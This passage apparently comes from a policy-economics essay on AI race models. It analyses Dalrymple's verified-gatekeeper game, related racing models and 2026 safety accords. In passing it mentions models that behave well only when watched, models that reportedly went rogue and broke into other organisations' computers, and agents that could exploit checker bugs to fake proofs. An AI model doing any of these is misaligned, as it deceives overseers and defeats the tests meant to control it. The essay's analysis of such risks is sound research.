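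How soon the restrictions end matters much more than what safe design earns in the meantime. Even if it earned nothing until then, mutual safety would still be an equilibrium as long as the restrictions ended within about 13 years. Raising α₀ from zero to 5 per cent extends this limit by only one year, to 14. The thesis's own round figures, 15 years and 5 per cent, are slightly too loose, because they make α about 49 per cent and leave the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

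The result is equally sensitive to the players' patience. Players who discount the future by more than about 9.5 per cent a year would be in a prisoner's dilemma even with 10 years of restriction and interim returns of 16.9 per cent. A company whose investors expect 15 per cent a year would value safe design only 37 per cent as highly as mainstream AI. The players in the thesis are more like a government that borrows at low rates than a start-up.

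Perceptions can change the game only if both rivals revise them. Dalrymple was exploring collaboration, including joint workshops, research visits and shared information, with priority for countries whose researchers are exempt from Britain's security vetting for sensitive subjects, which do not include China. Published results might still have persuaded the Chinese government, and most of the programme's mathematical tools were to be open to everyone, but the plan offered less direct contact with the rival that American developers most often cite as their reason to race.

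The programme also dropped a strand of work that was supposed to supply much of the economic evidence. The aim was to train a controller in simulation that had proven safety bounds and still outperformed controllers without them. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the selection of a team for this work because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities soon anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann reported in the revised thesis that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to its mathematical tools.

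### Players who disagree about the danger

The model gives both players the same beliefs, but one might think mainstream AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing an accident while the other puts the chance at 10 per cent. The optimist would then expect a payoff of 0.89 from racing alone and 0.66 from mutual safety, so it would race whatever the other did. Anticipating this, the pessimist would expect 0.08 from safe design and 0.28 from racing, so it would race too, despite believing that the race had a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

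Evidence about accident risk that both players accept would help here, but verification would not. In a stag hunt, inspections can reassure each player that the other is keeping to safe design, but here the optimist does not want to keep to it. A belief that alignment is hard therefore supports cooperation only when the least worried player shares it, and that player may have the strongest commercial reasons to doubt it.

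People may also respond to danger less than the model's players do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete over at least five rounds. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step. Unsafe development moved them forward one and a half steps and gave them a higher immediate payoff, but increased their risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

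Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their opponent's move in the previous round predicted their choices better than the maximum risk did, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI catastrophes, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the analysis of opponents' moves was exploratory. Still, the results suggest that a rival's visible restraint may encourage cooperation more than another warning about the danger. They fit the stag hunt, in which trust in the other player is decisive, better than the claim that higher risk alone will produce restraint.

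### Unequal players and larger groups

A 5 per cent chance of winning is reasonable for a player who adopts safe design alone if the two players are equal, but real rivals rarely are. A developer with a long lead might win despite the restrictions, and if its chance were above about 37 per cent, safe design would be its best choice even against a rival that races. The follower would have no such reason to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) both describe cases in which the leader pauses while the follower races. In Dalrymple's game, a leader with a 37 per cent chance of winning would reduce the total accident risk from 50 to 32 per cent by adopting safe design. This would require no agreement, but the risk would fall to 0.6 per cent if both developers adopted it.

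A larger group needs much more trust. Suppose there are ten developers, as in the earlier example, and a single racer can spoil the outcome for the rest. If the payoffs are otherwise the same, each developer needs to be 57 per cent sure that all nine others will choose safe design. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 94 per cent sure of each one. Developers watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent, and a public commitment by the leading few could raise everyone's confidence at once.

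### The assumed accidents

The 0.6 per cent accident risk for safe design is another chosen input, but the type of game is not very sensitive to it. With the other parameters unchanged, mutual safety remains an equilibrium until this risk reaches about 24 per cent. The trust required rises well before then, reaching 69 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. A gatekeeper much less reliable than Dalrymple hoped could still be worth adopting together, though players would be quicker to abandon it.

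The model also assumes, less visibly, that only the winner's AI can cause an accident, so two racers are no more dangerous than one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows that this kind of assumption can change which outcomes are equilibria, using a game in which each player decides whether to let AI systems design their own successors. In one example, the danger is great enough that a player alone would not start. If a second project adds its own danger to the first, neither player should start, whatever the other does. But if two projects are no more dangerous than one, both starting is an equilibrium alongside neither starting, because a player whose rival has already started faces no extra danger by starting too.

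Dalrymple's game is close to the second case. If each player's system could cause an accident independently, mutual racing would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and be worth only 0.14. Mutual safety would still be worth 0.65, and the trust a player needs to choose safety would fall from 57 to 31 per cent. As the ten-developer example showed, failures of mainstream AI would probably share many causes, so the trust needed should lie between those two figures.

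The model also sets the value of a catastrophe surprisingly high. In the formula for α, safe design would be worth 0, the same as an accident, if restrictions lasted for ever and allowed no earnings. The model thus treats a world that never profits from AI as being as bad as one in which AI has caused an irreversible catastrophe, which few people who fear human extinction would accept. If a catastrophe is instead as far below a world without AI's benefits as winning the race is above it, the game becomes a stag hunt at an accident risk of about 17 per cent instead of 34. At a risk of 50 per cent, each player then needs to be only 22 per cent sure that the other will choose safe design.

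This matters because many estimates of the danger are well below 50 per cent. Roussel and colleagues use a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, Dalrymple's values give a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual safety would need enforcement. The game becomes a stag hunt if the players consider a catastrophe at least 1.35 times as bad as winning is good, both measured against a world without AI's benefits.

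## Whether hard alignment makes racing more or less likely

Premise 3 of the objection, that hard alignment tends to come with races, is false in Dalrymple's game if both players know how dangerous mainstream AI is, because a higher accident risk turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But besides raising the accident risk, hard alignment may mean that safe methods take longer, safety research makes slow progress, and developers don't realise how hard the problem is. Premise 3 is true in some models that include these effects.

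### Believed danger and actual danger

Developers respond to the accident risk they believe in. The true risk only affects what happens to them afterwards. Suppose mainstream AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing an accident, but one player believes the chance is 20 per cent. With Dalrymple's other values unchanged, this player's payoffs are:

| Choices | Payoff the player expects | True payoff |
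|---|---|---|
| Both choose safe design | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The player races alone | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| The player chooses safe design alone | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Both race | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Like the optimist in the earlier example, the mistaken player races whatever its rival does. The rival then races too, because its payoff is 0.11 if it races and 0.05 if it doesn't. With both racing, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. Agreement would have been easy if both had known how hard alignment was, because each would have chosen safe design as long as it was at least 12 per cent sure that the other would too.

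The opposite mistake, overestimating the risk, can be harmless. If the true risk is 20 per cent and both players believe it is 80, they will probably settle on safe design and get 0.66 each. With correct beliefs, they would have raced and got 0.44. This result depends on Dalrymple's assumption that the winner is generous. If the winner were selfish, overestimating the risk would leave them worse off.

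The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is badly mistaken about the risk. If each developer independently has a one in ten chance of believing that the risk is too low to justify restraint, the chance that at least one believes this is 19 per cent with two developers and 65 per cent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only the capable programmes matter here, but optimists are probably over-represented among those too, because a developer that thinks the danger is small has more reason to start and less reason to hold back.

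*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) describes how a state that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in performance and too little in safety. A state that learns it is far behind may instead give up, which lowers the risk.

### How much of a lead cutting corners buys

Dalrymple's players can only choose between two designs, whereas developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) choose how careful to be. In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

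A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, so a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is low.

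Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is above 1. For two bitter rivals with e = 1 and μ = 1, the safety level is a half and so is the chance of disaster. Five such teams face an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity between the two rivals removes the risk altogether.

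When skipping safety gives a team a bigger lead, μ is lower and the teams are less careful. With μ at 0.5, the two rivals face a 75 per cent chance of disaster, and as μ approaches zero they take no precautions. This supports premise 3. If hard alignment means slow, expensive precautions, it makes the race worse.

The model has no separate measure of danger, because a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster. A small extension supplies one. Let such a team cause a disaster with probability d, and a team with safety level s with probability d(1 − s). The same balancing argument gives a total risk of 1 − dμ/(en), as long as this is between 0 and d. If the formula gives more than d, the teams take no precautions and the risk is simply d. For the two rivals, with μ back at 1, the results are:

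| Danger of taking no precautions (d) | Safety level chosen | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 67% | 0 | 67% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 50% |

Greater danger never makes the teams less careful. They ignore the danger up to 67 per cent, and the total risk rises with it. Above that level, they add precautions fast enough that the total risk falls as the danger grows.

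Hard alignment could raise d and lower μ at the same time. If d rises from 80 to 100 per cent while μ falls from 1 to 0.8, the total risk stays at 60 per cent. If μ falls to 0.5, the teams are as careful as they were originally, but the risk rises to 75 per cent because each lapse is more dangerous. Difficulty makes the teams more reckless only if μ falls below 0.5. Premise 3 therefore requires hard alignment to increase what a team gains by skimping on safety much more than it increases the danger.

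### When a lagging state takes the gamble

Governments may care more about using AI first, for instance in weapons or cyberattacks, than about building it first. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would deploy such a technology before learning how to control it.

The model has two states, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level at the end of each period. In every period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build causes a shared disaster with probability δ₀. A version one level below its knowledge is less likely to work but carries a smaller risk, δ₁. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and runs no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Enmity e is below 1, so both states would rather lose than share a disaster.

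A state at level 1 has no safer version to fall back on. To see its choice in a simplified form, suppose it has one last chance to act before its rival wins. Waiting means losing. Deploying causes a disaster with probability δ₀ and comes to nothing with probability σ₁, in which case the state loses anyway. Deploying is the better choice if

e(1 − σ₁) > δ₀.

If enmity is 0.3 and the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of coming to nothing, the laggard gambles when the risk of disaster is below 15 per cent. With the same values, the threshold is about 17 per cent in the full model, where the laggard might also catch up. Doubling the enmity doubles the simplified threshold to 30 per cent.

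So greater danger restrains the laggard here too, and it also restrains the leader. Below 17 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful version in every situation. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, and the states use their most powerful versions only if they are level. Above 20 per cent, neither deploys while one is behind, and if the laggard catches up they use the safer version. These are the safest equilibria, and worse ones may also exist. The overall chance of disaster is lowest when the technology is either very safe or very dangerous.

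Costlier safety works the other way. A state at level 2 can choose between a powerful version and a weaker, safer one. If it has one last chance to act, it prefers the powerful version when

e(σ₁ − σ₂) > δ₀ − δ₁,

where σ₂ is the chance that the powerful version comes to nothing. The left side is the performance that the state gives up by being careful, weighted by how much it minds losing. The right side is the danger it avoids. In the example, the safer version comes to nothing half the time and the powerful one 5 per cent of the time, and the safer version has a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The state then accepts a risk of up to 18.5 per cent. If the safer version came to nothing 70 per cent of the time, it would accept up to 24.5 per cent.

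Because of these thresholds, a modest safety improvement could raise the overall chance of disaster. If researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent, both states would start using it. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety result until it would reduce the risk substantially. A gatekeeper with the 0.6 per cent accident risk that Dalrymple assumed would avoid this problem, but a much less reliable one could still cause it if governments trusted it because it came with proofs.

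The same paper also argues that a closer race can be less dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, the risk falls as it catches up, because it can then compete with a safer version. A laggard with little chance of winning tends to wait. Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind American ones by Epoch AI's estimate, look more like a laggard with a real chance.

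### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Slowing down is worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month and reduces the danger of everything built later.

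What matters in this model is how much danger one more month of delay removes. Each of N companies wants to slow down as long as a month removes more than

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the size of the prize for commercial leadership, and κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the chance of winning it. With Gan's values this comes to about 8.3 per cent. A month of delay would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from, say, 25 to about 27 per cent before a company would accept it. If one rule slowed all three equally, nobody would lose ground, and they would accept a month that removed just 0.25 per cent.

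Gan sets the model so that the companies use half their computing for capability research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, then varies how productive safety research is.

| Productivity of safety research | Computing spent on capability | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
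| 1.25 times | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

The companies in the model race hardest at both ends of the range of safety research productivity. When safety research is productive, they speed up because there is less to fear, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gained. When it is a quarter less productive than the baseline, they also race at the maximum, because no month of delay reduces the danger enough to justify falling behind. Hard alignment, in the sense of less productive safety research, therefore makes racing more likely. A common rule would still cut the risk from 89 to 7.4 per cent, so agreement remains extremely valuable when no company will slow down alone. The figures are illustrative, and the companies in the model fix their research shares at the start and cannot react to events.

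Fudenberg and Koh, the economists who wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading AI gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If the risk of disaster per unit of time, λ, is constant once AI is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

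- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a danger of λ = 0.3, the firms can keep to a safe pace if safety advances at nine tenths of top speed, because λ is above both thresholds, 0.1 and 0.2. If safety advances at half of top speed, the thresholds rise to 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. The danger is the same in both cases, but waiting for slower safety research means giving up much more growth. If hard alignment slows the research this much, the firms could show restraint again only if it also raised the danger, here from 0.3 to at least 0.5.

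On a bleaker argument, no amount of danger is enough to deter racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting. A simple version uses Dalrymple's numbers. A player who is sure that its rival will race and that safe design can never win expects a payoff of (1 − p) × 0.55 from racing and (1 − p) × 0.1 from holding back, where p is the accident risk. The expected payoff from racing is 5.5 times as high for any p below 1.

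UChicago Harris (2026), a university account of research by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, describes firms in a similar position. They may race even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway and racing gives them a chance to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it.

The argument assumes that the rival will race regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, competitors also slow down when a firm credibly commits to slower, safer development. Fear discourages racing only among players who think their own restraint could change the outcome.

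### Visible and hidden failures

Hard alignment makes defecting more tempting because it raises the safety tax, the time and capability that a careful developer gives up. But it also raises the danger, which makes developers more willing to reach an agreement. Developers who do the safety work notice the tax because their projects take longer, while the danger becomes obvious only if something goes wrong early, where others can see it.

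Suppose two developers start out thinking that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, with a 90 per cent accident risk if it is hard and 10 per cent if it is easy. Alarming failures may occur during testing if alignment is hard, but not if it is easy. Several years pass without any. The first developer thinks hard alignment had a 90 per cent chance of producing a visible failure by then, and so lowers the probability that alignment is hard to 9 per cent, which makes the accident risk 17 per cent. The second thinks such failures usually stay hidden and had only a 10 per cent chance of showing up, and so still puts the probability that alignment is hard at 47 per cent and the accident risk at 48 per cent. In Dalrymple's game, a 17 per cent risk gives a prisoner's dilemma, so the first developer is determined to race, while a 48 per cent risk gives a stag hunt, so the second is willing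 to cooperate.

One alarming failure would raise both estimates to 90 per cent, and at that level even a little trust between the players is enough for them to cooperate. But failures might stay hidden until AI is powerful, for example if a model behaves well only when people are watching. Careful developers would then bear the extra burden of safety throughout, while everyone else sees good test results. Premise 3 is most plausible in this case.

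Secrecy about capabilities can also undermine restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay. A firm that breaks an agreement can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so at moderate levels of danger the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, finds that racing until disaster can become self-enforcing when news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly. If firms also have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

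Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that more information can increase risk. In their model, the risk for the two bitter rivals rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. Weak teams and closely matched ones then know that they have reason to cut corners. But teams in the model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. Knowing what a rival is doing is more useful when developers can respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

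### Restraint and competition in 2026

Events in 2026 fit the idea that visible failures make governments and companies more willing to reach agreements. As recently as June 2025, the G7 had issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). In August 2026, the White House met the leading American AI companies to discuss safety. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the talks followed several incidents in which advanced models seemingly went rogue. The companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Outsiders cannot easily check the framework's details or whether the companies comply with it.

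Some people at the companies racing to build frontier AI have also asked for a slower pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also cite an open letter that, according to its title, came from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

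This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who fear AI will simply race harder. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a binding limit. Critics say that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from newcomers. UChicago Harris cites Bueno de Mesquita's view that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company with either motive would sincerely want rules for everyone but keep racing without them.

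On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A leading developer therefore gave up a release over a safety problem, although no law required it to. But withholding a model from customers does not stop a company from using it internally or training the next one.

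The following day, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also recounts a *New York Times* report that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models broke into other organisations' computers. The decision to shelve a model shows that fear can stop a release at one company, but the dismissed concerns suggest that it may take a visible failure before that happens.

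The effect on rivals is uncertain too. If one of Gan's three companies almost stopped its capability research, the others would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three almost stopped, the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues describe, which race even though they believe the danger is real. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic warned of catastrophic or existential risks in a leaked prospectus that also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

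The broadest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding". It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

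Gan estimates that if audits under such an accord led every company to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies would also raise the share used for capability research to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent. The accord is evidence that fierce competitors can agree on inspections within weeks of a run of failures. They have not yet agreed to anything that would make one of them lose its lead, as a mandatory gatekeeper might.

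Competition law is an obstacle to cooperation no matter how frightened the companies are. The signers plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow research would be legally riskier, since rivals who jointly delay better products can look like a cartel. Gan sees a case for treating agreements on safety standards and research speed differently from deals on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

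The accord also covers only one country, since all six signers are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The same newsletter reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. So far, visible failures have led to this demand and to the accord's promise of audits, neither of which limits how fast developers in China and elsewhere can move.

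## What the guarantee costs, and how it compares with a halt

If the safety tax (the extra work, lost performance and delay that a gatekeeper adds) were close to zero, developers would install the gatekeeper for their own benefit and nobody would have to negotiate. But somebody has to write the world model and the specification and build the proof tools, and each new AI system needs its own proof. The verified system may also perform worse than an unverified one and be ready later.

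Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers pay the first part only once, whereas a company has to repeat thorough testing for every new model and is therefore tempted to cut it short. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper testing costs £10 million per model, while a specification and proof tools cost £100 million once and £2 million for each model after that. The gatekeeper is then cheaper in total from the thirteenth model onwards. A company that releases two models a year would reach that point in six and a half years. Ten such companies sharing the same tools would reach it in less than eight months.

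Each company would rather use tools that someone else has paid for, so a public funder is a natural source for the £100 million. Dalrymple wanted ARIA's mathematical tools to be open, mainly so that they would be adopted faster.

Reuse works best when a new AI takes over an old task. A specification for the electricity grid will also work for the next grid controller, but a hospital needs a different one. Even on the grid, engineers have to update the world model as households install solar panels.

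The other parts of the tax don't shrink with reuse. In one design Dalrymple describes, the verifier must confirm before every action that a backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state. If the proof fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, sacrificing performance for safety.

In a race, delay is the guarantee's biggest drawback. In Dalrymple's two-player game, even if a winner who uses the gatekeeper keeps all of AI's value, a developer whose rival races should refuse the gatekeeper unless the developer's chance of winning with it is at least 24 per cent. Dalrymple put that chance at 5 per cent. The 24 per cent threshold assumes that mainstream AI has a 50 per cent accident risk. If the risk is 15 per cent, the threshold rises to 42 per cent, which leaves little room for delay. Developers who act alone can therefore accept a slower gatekeeper when alignment is harder.

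### What ARIA's targets allow

ARIA's targets are for restrictions to last less than 15 years and for AI to earn more than 5 per cent of its unconstrained value in the meantime. These targets allow a large loss. At exactly 15 years and 5 per cent, the players give up 51 per cent of AI's value. If restrictions last 10 years and AI earns 16.9 per cent in the meantime, as Dalrymple expected, they give up 34 per cent.

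The 5 per cent is harder to reach than it sounds. If unconstrained AI would be worth £20 trillion a year, again an invented figure, restricted AI would have to be worth £1 trillion a year. The programme planned a much smaller proof of concept, in at least one narrow field where full use of verified AI would be worth billions of pounds in total.

Success there would show that verified AI can be profitable. This matters because, as Dalrymple put it, safety is no use unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". But he looked for unusually suitable fields, where scientists already understand the basics, events are reasonably predictable and AI is kept out because it is unreliable. An economy that relied on verified AI for a decade would also need it in less suitable fields.

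### Kolly and Segerie's critique

The best-known objection to the tax predates ARIA's programme. In 2023, Dalrymple was proposing the Open Agency Architecture, an early form of the plan. AI models close to human level would help experts turn scientific knowledge into a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI inside the simulation, prove that it avoided catastrophes there, and use it to end the acute risk period. Kolly and Segerie explained the plan with Dalrymple's help in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, and then criticised it.

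They first objected that training an AI this way would be slow and expensive, and that the major labs would have to agree to stop developing larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power.

Only AI close to general intelligence could write such a world model. Kolly and Segerie thought this required more ability than publishing papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and they regarded being able to publish there as the threshold for AI that improves itself. The labs would therefore have to hold back just when going further was most tempting and most dangerous, so the plan "demands robust global coordination". If one major lab refused, or if general AI arrived early, the plan could fail quickly.

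They also doubted that the specification was politically workable. Someone would first have to decide who the stakeholders were (countries, religions, companies, people not yet born) and how much weight each should get. The stakeholders would then have to bargain over what the AI should do.

Dalrymple replied in an annex to the same post. He conceded that the architecture does not directly govern AI research, but argued that it makes agreement easier. Each stakeholder would supply its own goals, and even its own world model. A bargaining procedure would then choose among the policies where no change could help one stakeholder without hurting another. Decision-makers have more reason to join a coalition if they can see that the result will be fair to them. He added that they must also believe that even the winner of a race would face a real chance of catastrophe, a belief he thought was already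 fairly widespread.

His own later model supports the point about fairness. Suppose both players stop and earn nothing in the meantime, with a 50 per cent risk of an accident if either races. The agreement is self-enforcing for up to 13 years if the eventual winner shares almost equally, as the model assumes, but for only two and a half years if the winner leaves the loser just 10 per cent. Fair sharing therefore encourages cooperation far more than any plausible income from restricted AI. But governments could make the same promise in a treaty without a gatekeeper.

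In this model, the one-year halt that Kolly and Segerie thought so demanding is also modest, giving up about 5 per cent of AI's value. Two players who both put the accident risk above 6 per cent could keep to it without enforcement, though near that limit each would have to be almost certain that the other would too. If they put the risk at 50 per cent, each would need to be only 30 per cent sure.

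A reviewer who later commented under the post doubted that the tax was politically acceptable, even if the technical parts worked. The reviewer also thought it implausible that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and considered such a factory about the least that AI must deliver to be useful. If the reviewer is right, restricted AI would earn very little, and ARIA's target of 5 per cent would be out of reach.

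In another later review, one of the post's two authors called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought", but said the same was true of every other plan. This author's main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers was the lack of prototypes. However, Kolly and Segerie had also seen a political advantage in the plan, because it offers governments something to build together, which is easier to pitch than a slow-down.

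### Cheap proofs and expensive models

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees imposed a very high burden even for simple properties of software, because they took highly specialised work. The amount of such work needed has since fallen sharply. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an intermediate stage, in which an AI agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human to manage the project.

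In 2026, a team of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Humans guided the agents only with occasional short instructions about what to do next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, but the agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

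The agents produced about six billion tokens of output. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that this would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalise the theorem, has a grant of £1 million over five years. The comparison is rough because his project has wider aims and Anthropic used an internal model.

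A larger proof followed in October. It was of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, which originally took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages to prove. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a checked version in 24 days. Formalising a single component, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years, according to the Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026).

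Mathematicians had already agreed on what these projects should prove, but there is no such agreement for a safety proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line, and it was already in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. By contrast, one specification in Dalrymple's thesis requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Before anyone can prove this, people have to define harm and describe what would happen if the AI acted and if it did nothing.

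Agents working on a proof also find out immediately whether a step is valid, so they can try millions of steps. No program can check a world model this way. To learn how often a grid's batteries fail in cold weather, for example, engineers have to measure failures through the winter.

Length also matters more for a world model than for a proof, because people have to audit the world model but not the proof. If an expert can review 500 lines a day, a world model of 13 million lines would take one person about 120 years of work. Mathlib is already short of reviewers. The Next Web reports that it has around 3,000 contributions waiting and cannot currently accept the Fermat proof, because its human reviewers are reluctant to review AI-written code.

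The checker needs some human attention too. Lean has recently had bugs that a determined agent could in principle exploit to prove anything, so Buzzard inspected about 100 lines of the Fermat code that were neither definitions nor proofs, and concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely. A gatekeeper would have to withstand AI systems with much more to gain from a false proof.

Suppose a gatekeeper for a national grid costs £100 million, of which £60 million goes on proofs, £25 million on the world model and £15 million on agreeing the specification. If proofs become a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to £40.6 million. Even if proofs become free, the world model and the specification still cost £40 million.

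AI can reduce the other work as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. Writing knowledge in a formal language also exposes gaps. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe finding a problem in a published argument and having to take another route. This kind of check catches faulty reasoning, but it would not catch a false measurement that every source repeated.

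Some specifications are easy to write. Dalrymple gives the example of protecting hearing, which engineers can do by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without any theory of music. Software is another favourable case because much of what matters happens inside the computer. ARIA has moved towards software, and in November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He also expected AI companies to want the programme's tools for training, since a proof checker is harder for a model to fool than a set of test cases. Companies would then have a selfish reason to learn the methods, but they could train models on proofs and still release them without a gatekeeper.

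Proofs now take less effort to produce, which therefore helps most with secure software and narrow control systems. For a general model that acts throughout the economy, most of the work has always been in describing the world.

### A gate or a halt

If low cost is not enough and developers have to agree on a gatekeeper, they could also agree to halt development. Some people already want a halt, and a proposed treaty would postpone superintelligence. Dalrymple's game can represent a halt as safe design that earns nothing until the restrictions end. The table gives the longest period two players would keep to an agreement without enforcement, with his other values unchanged.

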